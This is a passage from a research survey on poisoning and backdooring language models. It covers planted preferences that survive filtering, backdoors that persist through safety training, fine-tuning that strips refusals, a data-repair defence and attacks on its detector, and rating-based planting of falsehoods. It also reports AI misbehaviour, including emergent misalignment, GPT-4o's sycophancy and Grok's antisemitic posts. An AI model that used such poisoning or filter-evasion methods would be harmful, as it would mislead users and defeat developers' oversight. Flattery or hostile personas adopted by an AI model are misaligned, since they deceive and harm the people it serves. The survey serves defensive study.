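Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found an attack whose success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. They planted a liking for a person, country or religion without a trigger. For example, they told a model to love the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to everyday requests, and removed all the answers that seemed to refer to or praise the country. Another model fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

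In one experiment on Catholicism, a dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples. Both were 40% poisoned, so doubling the number of poisoned examples without changing their proportion made little difference.

The lack of a trigger may explain the difference from Souly and colleagues' results. Clean text hardly ever contains a rare trigger, so it doesn't contradict the backdoor. A general liking can affect the answer to any request, so every clean answer helps train the model to answer without it. If this explanation is right, a large clean dataset should protect a chatbot better against general rudeness than against insults tied to a rare word. The Virginia Tech experiments can't confirm this because they didn't vary the size of their datasets.

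A well-known politician is probably an intermediate case. His name appears so rarely in most instruction data that 52 slanted answers can have a large effect, but a developer could add a few hundred fair answers about him. Doing this for every person and company would be impractical, and an attacker may choose somebody the developer has never heard of.

Draganov and colleagues' attack is worrying because filtering didn't stop it. They told a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, and had another model rewrite every answer, but none of the 11 defences they tried on the data worked consistently. The sample answers are as bland as "59°" for a temperature conversion, so a filter has no biased sentence to find.

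The danger to ordinary users is less certain. In most of the experiments all the training data was poisoned, a share few attackers could achieve. The main test used 50 variations of a request to name a favourite person or thing, and measured how often the model chose the promoted subject or something similar. A model that names Ronald Reagan as its favourite president won't necessarily give slanted answers about tax policy. The results also varied a lot. In one set of tests with 20,000 examples, the attack promoting Reagan succeeded 96% of the time on one model and 6% on another.

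### Does later training remove a backdoor?

A backdoor planted in pretraining harms users only if it survives the fine-tuning and safety training that usually follow. Souly and colleagues' main experiment ended with pretraining, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished chatbot.

Their smaller tests suggest that further training on clean data weakens backdoors. When Pythia's pretraining continued on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the 100,000 clean examples that followed reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Poison mixed evenly through the fine-tuning data was much more effective, and a developer who shuffles the data would mix it this way.

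They also simulated safety training against the German backdoor by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Training on 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5, and this kind of training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia.

This simulation favoured the developer, because the new examples contradicted exactly what the attacker had planted. Real safety training does nearly the same for insults, since it includes many polite replies to hostile messages, but it is less likely to include balanced answers about a particular politician. A politely worded planted opinion might therefore survive training that removes a planted insult, although none of these tests compared the two.

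Other studies disagree about how well backdoors survive. Souly and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, in which backdoors planted in pretraining survived later training if they made the model produce gibberish, but mostly did not if they unlocked harmful answers. They also cite Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors planted in a model from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. This result doesn't show that poisoned web pages would have the same effect, because Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning.

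Two October 2026 studies of agents also found that backdoors can persist. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, and further training that rewarded successful work did not consistently remove the rest. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors succeeded more often in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this. Their backdoor produced a fixed piece of text, which is easier to plant than a behaviour that adapts to the situation.

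Even a small remaining success rate can matter when the trigger is a popular subject. If 10,000 users a day ask a chatbot about a politician and the planted opinion appears in 8% of the replies, 800 users a day get a biased answer.

### Detecting and removing backdoors

Das and colleagues tried two tools that can remove a backdoor even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer, because triggers tend to cause abrupt changes. CleanGen checks each word the suspect model generates against a trusted model. If the suspect model gives the word a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with the trusted model's output.

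Both tools reduced the planted bias, but each either substantially reduced general ability or required a lot of extra computing. CleanGen also needs a trusted model for comparison, and if both models had been trained on the same poisoned web pages, the comparison might show nothing unusual.

A developer could instead train a detector to recognise inputs that set off the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested this with triggers made of up to ten pieces of text that all had to appear together. When every input was labelled correctly, the defender typically needed about as many examples as the attacker had used, and never fewer. But labelling the inputs requires knowing which ones contain the trigger, and a developer who knew that would already have found the backdoor.

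Draganov and colleagues also tested the finished models, for instance by asking directly about their preferences or by using another model to question them at length. These audits sometimes exposed a planted preference that every filter had missed. They worked less well when the researchers had tied the preference to a password, because the auditor didn't have the password.

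## Toxic fine-tuning of safety-trained models and its repair, 2023 to 2026

Companies usually build their own chatbots by fine-tuning a safety-trained model on their own conversations. If an attacker has slipped abuse into those conversations, the model learns from it after its safety training, which then gives little protection. In one direct test with offensive examples, a safety-trained model became more abusive than two older chatbots without modern safety training. Developers can undo most of the damage, but filtering the data isn't enough.

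### How few examples undo safety training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat. Their smallest harmful dataset had 10 examples, each pairing a harmful request with an answer that complied. They sent each model 330 new harmful requests on subjects such as malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers got the worst score before and after fine-tuning. The rates before fine-tuning vary because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset.

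| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | LLaMA-2-Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary requests) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary requests) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues compromised GPT-3.5's safety training by fine-tuning the model on 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Doing the same to LLaMA-2-Chat took only five updates to its weights. They conclude that safety training makes fairly superficial changes to a model.

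The examples of obedience trained the model to put the user's instructions first. They used harmless requests and contained no toxic words, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of requests and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. The model may forget its refusals while it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse. The damage was greater with a higher learning rate or smaller batches, so a careless developer could cause it without any attacker.

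Like the backdoor tests on Llama 3.1, these tests measured compliance with harmful requests. A model that no longer refuses such requests may still be polite in ordinary conversation.

Moderation tools missed much of the openly harmful data too. Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's tool flagged 21% of the 100 harmful answers and Google's Perspective API flagged 17%. GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the worst score, so a better detector was possible. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca instead, adding 250 refusals cut the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Neither mixture returned the rate to its level before fine-tuning.

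*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) lists many other set-ups in which later researchers confirmed the basic result, including fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 study by He and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on the harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones inside the model weakened its safety. An attacker doesn't need the model's weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) covers attacks through companies' fine-tuning services, in which each uploaded example looks innocent to a moderator who reads it on its own.

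### Toxic conversations in the fine-tuning data

Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat, and the same versions of BART and BlenderBot as in the 2023 experiments, on polite conversations from PersonaChat mixed with two kinds of bad examples. The offensive examples included insults, threats and hate speech, and made up 12,000 of 40,000 context-response pairs, an injection rate of 30%. The subtler examples were biased opinions, agreement with abuse, and replies that ignored a user's distress, such as a mention of self-harm. They made up 2,200 of 22,000 pairs, or 10%.

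The researchers then gave each chatbot 1,000 contexts of the kind that had led to bad replies in the collected data:

| Chatbot | No offensive examples | 30% offensive | No subtle examples | 10% subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 4.6% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 69.9% |
| BART | 2.5% | 22.8% | 10.0% | 79.8% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 8.8% | 50.8% | 13.1% | 59.6% |

LLaMA-2-Chat was the only one of the three models with modern safety training, yet offensive examples affected it most. This doesn't prove that safety training made it more vulnerable, because it was also about 17 times as large as BlenderBot, and the researchers fine-tuned it by a different method with a much higher learning rate. A larger model may learn more from the same examples, whether or not they are offensive.

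LLaMA-2-Chat also has the highest rate of the three when fine-tuned without any offensive examples, at 8.8%. Cheruvu and colleagues attribute such rates to toxicity already present in the original models. Another possibility is that fine-tuning on harmless small talk weakened LLaMA-2-Chat's safety training, given the results with Alpaca and Dolly. They could have checked by testing the original model on the same contexts, but they report no such test.

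The subtle examples did much more damage to BART and BlenderBot at a third of the injection rate. A chatbot can probably produce a biased opinion or a statement of agreement more easily than an insult, because the sentence is otherwise normal.

All three chatbots gave almost no bad replies on clean contexts. In the 2023 experiments, at the same 30% rate, BART had given toxic replies to more than a fifth of clean inputs. The difference may come from how the researchers mixed the data. The clean contexts came from PersonaChat, where every training reply was polite, and the bad replies came from other collections with rougher contexts. A model trained on this mix can learn to be polite in conversations that look like PersonaChat and abusive elsewhere. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, the trolls had put their insults into ordinary conversations.

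Users who aren't hostile could suffer too. The contexts in which the poisoned chatbots gave bad replies include messages from people who say that life isn't worth living.

### Repairing the data and the chatbot

The defence, called Optimus, has four steps:

1. Flag the bad examples. Any toxicity classifier will do. Cheruvu and colleagues built one by showing each example to LLaMA-2-Chat and asking whether it was safe to continue the conversation. If the model gave "no" a probability of at least 0.5, they flagged the example.
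2. Replace the bad replies. The context stays in the data, but a good reply takes the place of the flagged one. It can be a stock sentence that politely declines to comment, or a sympathetic reply that another safety-trained model writes for that context.
3. Fine-tune the chatbot on the corrected data.
4. Train the chatbot to prefer the good reply to the bad one. For every flagged example, the developer now has two replies to the same context, and can train the chatbot to make one more probable and the other less so.

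The fourth step uses an existing technique called direct preference optimization, which maximises this quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is the context, π is the chatbot in training, and π with the subscript "ref" is a frozen copy of it from the end of step 3. The first fraction shows how much more probable the good reply has become since then, and the second shows the same for the bad reply. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and 𝔼 averages over all flagged examples.

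At the start, the chatbot and its copy are identical, so both fractions are 1, both logarithms are 0, and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, then with β at 0.3, the value the researchers used, the difference is 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.42, and σ rises to 0.60. If the good reply becomes ten times as probable and the bad one a tenth as probable, σ reaches 0.80. The formula rewards changes relative to the copy, which discourages the chatbot from drifting far from what it learned in step 3. A lower β allows more drift. In one test, reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 cut bad replies from 10.9% to 7.5% but made the chatbot slightly worse at predicting ordinary conversation.

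The next table shows how often LLaMA-2-Chat gave bad replies after each kind of repair. The aim was to get those rates down to what they were without poisoning, which was 8.8% for offensive examples and 13.1% for subtle ones.

| Examples and detector | Filter only | Steps 1 to 3, written replies | All steps, stock reply | All steps, written replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, LLaMA-2-Chat | 28.2% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
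| Offensive, OpenAI | 38.0% | 27.5% | 2.8% | 15.4% |
| Offensive, Perspective | 29.0% | 14.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Subtle, LLaMA-2-Chat | 44.1% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Subtle, OpenAI | 53.0% | 19.5% | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| Subtle, Perspective | 51.7% | 16.9% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

Filtering alone missed the target for all three chatbots. BlenderBot came closest, with toxic replies to 6.5% of the offensive contexts after filtering with the LLaMA-2-Chat detector, compared with 4.6% without poisoning. That detector caught 85.8% of the offensive examples, so a filter would leave about 1,700 of the 12,000, which would make up 6% of the remaining data. That was enough for LLaMA-2-Chat to give toxic replies in 28.2% of the tests.

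With the same detector, replacing the flagged replies works better than deleting the flagged pairs, probably because it teaches the chatbot good answers to hostile messages. After deletion, nearly all the remaining examples of how to answer hostility are the 1,700 bad ones that the detector missed. After replacement, those 1,700 are outnumbered by about 10,300 good replies to similar messages. For BlenderBot and BART, steps 1 to 3 were sufficient with every detector.

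LLaMA-2-Chat also needed step 4, preference training. The detectors missed most replies that disregarded distress: OpenAI's tool found only 36.5% of them, and Perspective only 19.7%. With OpenAI's tool and written replies, step 4 cut the rate for this kind of reply from 34.3% to 20.4%. Cheruvu and colleagues argue that the chatbot learns a general preference from the flagged pairs that extends to examples the detector missed. Preference training also needs the corrected data, since the rate for subtle examples was 30.9% without the replacement step and 3.2% with every step.

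### Where the repair fell short

The full method missed its target in one of the 12 combinations. With OpenAI's tool and written replies, LLaMA-2-Chat gave toxic replies to 15.4% of the offensive contexts, well below the 50.8% without a defence but above the target of 8.8%. The tool had found just over half of the offensive examples, so more than 5,000 remained in the data.

The same tool was good enough with a stock reply. A chatbot probably learns one sentence repeated thousands of times more easily than thousands of different ones, just as BlenderBot had learned repetitive abuse more easily than varied abuse. But stock replies make conversation duller. When Meta's researchers always used the same sentence to change the subject, their chatbot changed the subject far too often. Written replies fitted the conversation better than stock ones in five of the six comparisons, according to an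 automatic coherence score.

The researchers also deliberately weakened the detector so that it found only 15% to 45% of one kind of subtle example. The method still worked when the missed examples were biased opinions or disregard of distress, with total rates between 8.2% and 13.9%. When they were agreement with abuse, the largest group, the total was 46% with the detector finding 15% of them and still 28.3% with it finding 45%. The paper's claim that the method tolerates "extreme biases" in the detector is therefore true for two of the three kinds.

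The measured rates are probably all too low, because the classifier that judged the replies had a recall of only about 60%. The comparison between defences should still hold, unless a repaired chatbot's remaining bad replies are the kind the classifier misses.

The method doesn't try to preserve the original model's safety training, which Cheruvu and colleagues leave to future work. A chatbot that has stopped insulting people might therefore still help someone write malware. The method is also slower. Fine-tuning with step 4 took 2.5 hours on two powerful processors instead of the usual 1.2, and flagging the examples and writing the replies took another 1.6 hours.

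A rival method, StarDSS, scores each part of a reply during fine-tuning and reduces the influence of the unsafe parts. With StarDSS, LLaMA-2-Chat still gave bad replies to 54.3% of the subtle contexts, hardly better than with no defence. Its classifier detected these examples poorly, and one of the training runs failed. Cheruvu and colleagues ran this test with the recommended settings, and the developers of StarDSS might have got better results.

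### Attackers who know about the repair

An attacker who knows how the defence works can attack either the detector or the model that writes the good replies. Cheruvu and colleagues tried both attacks, using LLaMA-2-Chat as the detector and as the victim model.

In the first test, software reworded the bad examples to fool a detector of this type. The defence held bad replies to 0.2% for offensive examples and 1.8% for subtle ones. However, the rewording had lowered the detector's recall by less than three percentage points, so the result mainly shows that the attack was weak.

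Next, they put text in the examples telling the detector to approve them. The detector's recall rose by 3.2 points instead of falling, because its own instructions came after the example. If those instructions had come first, recall would have fallen by 37.9 points.

In the third, much stronger attack, the attacker used a complete copy of the detector to compute text that made bad examples pass. The detector's recall fell by 52.2 points, but only 7.9% of the chatbot's replies were bad, below the 13.1% without poisoning. Since the detector had largely failed, the later steps did what the researchers had designed them to do.

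The last attack corrupted the good replies. The attacker added text to the contexts that made the model writing the replacements produce toxic ones in 10.5% of cases, so step 4 trained the chatbot to prefer some toxic replies. The rate of bad replies was 17.3%, compared with 50.1% without a defence. The defence missed its target again, though the attacker needed full knowledge of the system. A developer who used the stock sentence would avoid this weakness, because the attacker could not corrupt it.

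### Hostile replies from data without hostile words

All these repairs depend on finding at least some of the bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, results first released in February 2025) fine-tuned models on data that a toxicity classifier would not have flagged. The data consisted of 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. GPT-4o learned to write insecure code. It also began to answer harmless questions unrelated to programming by giving violent or illegal advice, praising Nazi ideology and claiming that AI should enslave humans.

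The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after fine-tuning and never before it. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time, while weaker models almost never did. These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the questions were open-ended and gave a malicious model ample opportunity to answer badly.

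Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become malicious, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The insecure code was identical, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model infers malicious intent from answers that secretly give users dangerous code, and then says other things a malicious character would say. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, as in Qi and colleagues' tests, complied but did not become malicious in general, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Fine-tuning can therefore damage a model in two different ways, and a test for one may miss the other.

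Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, so it doesn't depend on safety training that has gone wrong.

### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that bad advice has the same effect as bad code. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than ridiculous advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the normal one, so safety training made little difference in this experiment.

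As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Wang and colleagues used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split these lists into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to be active for one kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then changed the activity of each one and observed what the model wrote.

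Ten features had a strong effect on malicious replies. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". When they increased it in the normal GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil villain. When they reduced it in a malicious model, its malicious replies mostly stopped. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

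Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people in pretraining, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model imitate the nasty ones more, because they would give such advice, and it reproduces their other habits too, including abuse. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Increasing a single feature produced malicious replies up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the text behind these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

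The toxic persona feature could warn developers of a problem before users notice it. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that the feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while their ordinary test still found no malicious replies. Those replies appeared when 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data was bad. Monitoring the feature requires access to the model's internals and knowing which feature to watch.

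The damage was easy to repair. Training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced malicious replies to 0.1%. Training on 120 correct answers about health reduced them to 0.5%, though the model trained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of damage may be harder to reverse.

It is uncertain how often real conversations cause broad misalignment, because language models wrote most of the datasets for these experiments. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, the models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. A troll who wants an abusive chatbot can get one more easily by supplying abusive text than bad advice. Bad advice is more dangerous when someone uses it to get past filters, or when it enters a dataset by accident and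 nobody checks the data for accuracy.

### Results from 2026

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment. GPT-4o again became more malicious on all six tests, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception. The paper also covers open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Models that had behaved better before fine-tuning tended to worsen more, with a correlation of −0.60 that didn't depend on their size. Part of that correlation could arise because a model with a high initial score has further to fall. The effect isn't universal, and the paper cites earlier work that found none in one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

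Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies a lot from question to question. A developer who tests a fine-tuned chatbot on a handful of questions could therefore easily pick ones that still get good answers. The model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would turn bad.

Filtering may fail even when the data contains nothing but numbers. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used a GPT-4.1 model that had become malicious after training on insecure code to generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but models fine-tuned on the rest could still become malicious. This resembles the hidden liking for a country or a politician in *Phantom Transfer*. Developers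 are most exposed to it when they train on the output of another company's model.

These experiments used models that mostly date from 2024 and 2025, so their percentages may not apply to the assistants of late 2026.

### Should developers keep some toxic text?

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue against removing too much toxic text from pretraining data. They trained small models, with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up as much as 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic.

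The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts to the one trained with 10%. The toxicity scores come from Perspective and run from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a rise means the treatment has harmed the model's general ability.

| Treatment | No 4chan: toxicity | Loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
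| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.27 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without them. After every treatment, the 4chan model was less toxic. Fine-tuning made very little difference. The biggest gain came from steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates a reply. The 4chan model was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering, and weak steering did less harm to general ability. Steering became less effective again when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

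Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents ideas. It has more ideas to store than it has separate places for, so the directions that represent them overlap. They measure the overlap of an idea *i* with the others like this:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each *v* is the direction for one idea and has a length of 1. If the directions for toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.5, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it half a unit away from medicine. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect is a fifth as large. In a toy model, a rare idea's overlap with other ideas fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. A model trained on very little abusive text may therefore have a direction for abuse that overlaps heavily with others, so that a developer can't remove it without damaging something else.

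They also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests and computed text designed to break down refusals. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. A gap this large could be due to chance with only 200 requests.

Poisoning can still be harmful despite these results. The developer in this experiment chose the toxic text, knew how much there was, and detoxified the model afterwards. An attacker adds text without the developer's knowledge, often after the last detoxification step, and that text may be about a single person or subject. The models were also very small, and the best share of toxic text would probably differ for a large one.

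Li and colleagues didn't test what fine-tuning on abuse does to the treated model. They cite earlier findings that detoxifying a model bypasses the mechanism for toxic text without removing it, and that later fine-tuning can easily reactivate it. A model that represents abuse clearly might even relearn it faster. A developer who keeps 4chan posts in the pretraining data would need to check this before letting customers fine-tune the model.

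## Ratings, memory and web text as ways in, 2023 to 2026

Although ordinary users of an assistant such as ChatGPT can't add insults directly to its training data, they can rate its replies, and the developer may train the model on those ratings. They can also post text on the web, where the assistant may find it while answering someone else's question.

Ratings change the model's weights. Web pages the assistant looks up, notes it keeps about a user and standing instructions from its developer change only what the model reads before it replies, and their effect ends if someone deletes them. Public posts can have both effects, because developers also collect them for training. Kumari reports in *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* that Reddit has licensed its content to OpenAI and Google, among others, to improve their AI products.

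### Planting a statement with ratings

A troll who can only rate replies would seem to have to wait for a bad one before he can reward it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe a way to avoid the wait:

1. The attacker writes a message containing a true statement and a false one, and asks the model to choose between them at random.
2. If the model gives the false statement, he rates it up. If it gives the true one, he rates it down.
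3. The developer combines his ratings with everybody else's and trains the model on all of them.
4. The model becomes more likely to give the false statement to people who ask an ordinary question about the subject.

The random choice is important because the attacker can't reward a statement the model never produces, and training would have little to change if the model always produced it. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time, respectively.

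Most of the experiments used a training method called KTO, which needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each reply. Training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-\sigma\!\left(f\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - z_0\right)\right)\right]$$

Here *y* is the reply to message *x*, and the fraction, β and σ have the same roles as in direct preference optimization. The rating *f* is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, and *z*₀ accounts for how far the model has drifted overall.

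At the start, the fraction is 1 and *z*₀ is 0, so the quantity is 0.5. If a reply then becomes ten times as probable, with β at 0.1 (the value the researchers used) and *z*₀ still close to 0, the quantity falls to 0.44 if the reply had a thumbs up and rises to 0.56 if it had a thumbs down. The formula does not depend on whether the reply is true or decent, or on who rated it.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings instead of sending them to a real company. They trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them poisoned, then asked it to choose between a true and a false statement. The model chose false statements that described an invented animal as real 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the ordinary question to the end of his message. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge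 test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

Random guessing between two statements would give 50%, so these results are less dramatic than they look. The attack on the invented animal mostly moved the model from reliably choosing the right answer to nearly guessing.

The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, as in the backdoor experiments. With 100 poisoned examples of false news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time. Ordinary ratings are mostly about other subjects, so they do little to correct a false claim about one company. However, a large assistant may collect millions of ratings, far more than the experiments tested.

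The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the planted answer only 16% of the time. When the researchers put false answers directly into the training data, without the random choice, 200 examples were enough to make the model repeat the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference training can therefore plant a false belief thoroughly, but what the model learns from the attacker's odd message transfers poorly to ordinary questions.

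Insecure code was an exception. After training with 200 poisoned examples, the model included the planted flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it something new.

They also tried direct preference optimization and describe the effect as comparable, but their figures are far below most of the results with KTO. They report 11% for the choice between two statements and 5% for open-ended answers. An assistant's vulnerability may therefore depend a good deal on its developer's training method.

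The experiments didn't include insults or prejudice. An insult would probably be harder to plant than a false statement, because a safety-trained model may refuse to write it even as one of two options, and the attacker would then have no insult to rate up. The model is more likely to repeat a biased opinion in polite words. If that opinion already appears in the model's training text, the attack might work as it did with insecure code, by making the model more likely to say something it could already say.

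The insecure code itself is less likely to make the model hostile. Betley and colleagues found that training on such code made models malicious only when the user hadn't asked for the flaw. In this attack, the user's message mentions the flaw.

### Honest ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

Ratings can make a model worse even without an attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day, which took about 24 hours.

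OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Here is how that can happen, with invented numbers. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. Users rated honestly in both cases, and only the weight given to their ratings changed.

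OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People can rate praise for a business plan immediately, but they may not learn for months that the plan was bad.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the flattery. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had encouraged it in training. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

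Filters for unreliable users, like the ones Meta's researchers developed, would not have helped, because the users were giving their real opinions. Flattery isn't toxic in itself, but a chatbot that learns to please people may also agree with their prejudices, as BlenderBot did when it answered offensive comments with "I know right?". OpenAI doesn't report any such replies from the April update.

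The two statements confirm that ChatGPT users' ratings affected training in 2025. Neither mentions a check for dishonest ratings or a limit on ratings per account, so they don't show how well the attack from *LLM Hypnosis* would work on ChatGPT.

Users supply chat text as well as ratings. Whether a company keeps that text and trains on it depends on the assistant and its privacy agreement, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* If the company leaves a troll's chats out of its training data, he can't poison the model by chatting, but he can still post on sites where the company collects text.

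### Notes that an assistant keeps

Some assistants store notes about a user and read them in later chats. These notes resemble what users taught ALICE's successors through the "learn" instruction, which only the same user could retrieve. Notes full of bigoted opinions may affect the replies that user gets for months, but they aren't included in other users' chats. OpenAI said memory had made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect.

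Stored text is more dangerous when it comes from somebody else. Some AI agents temporarily store what they find on the web during a long task. If an agent saves a planted sentence early on, it may use it in its final answer. This happened in experiments in 2026, when Cornell researchers attacked a research agent called Co-STORM.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on X, formerly Twitter, that mention it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that it did some of this without being asked.

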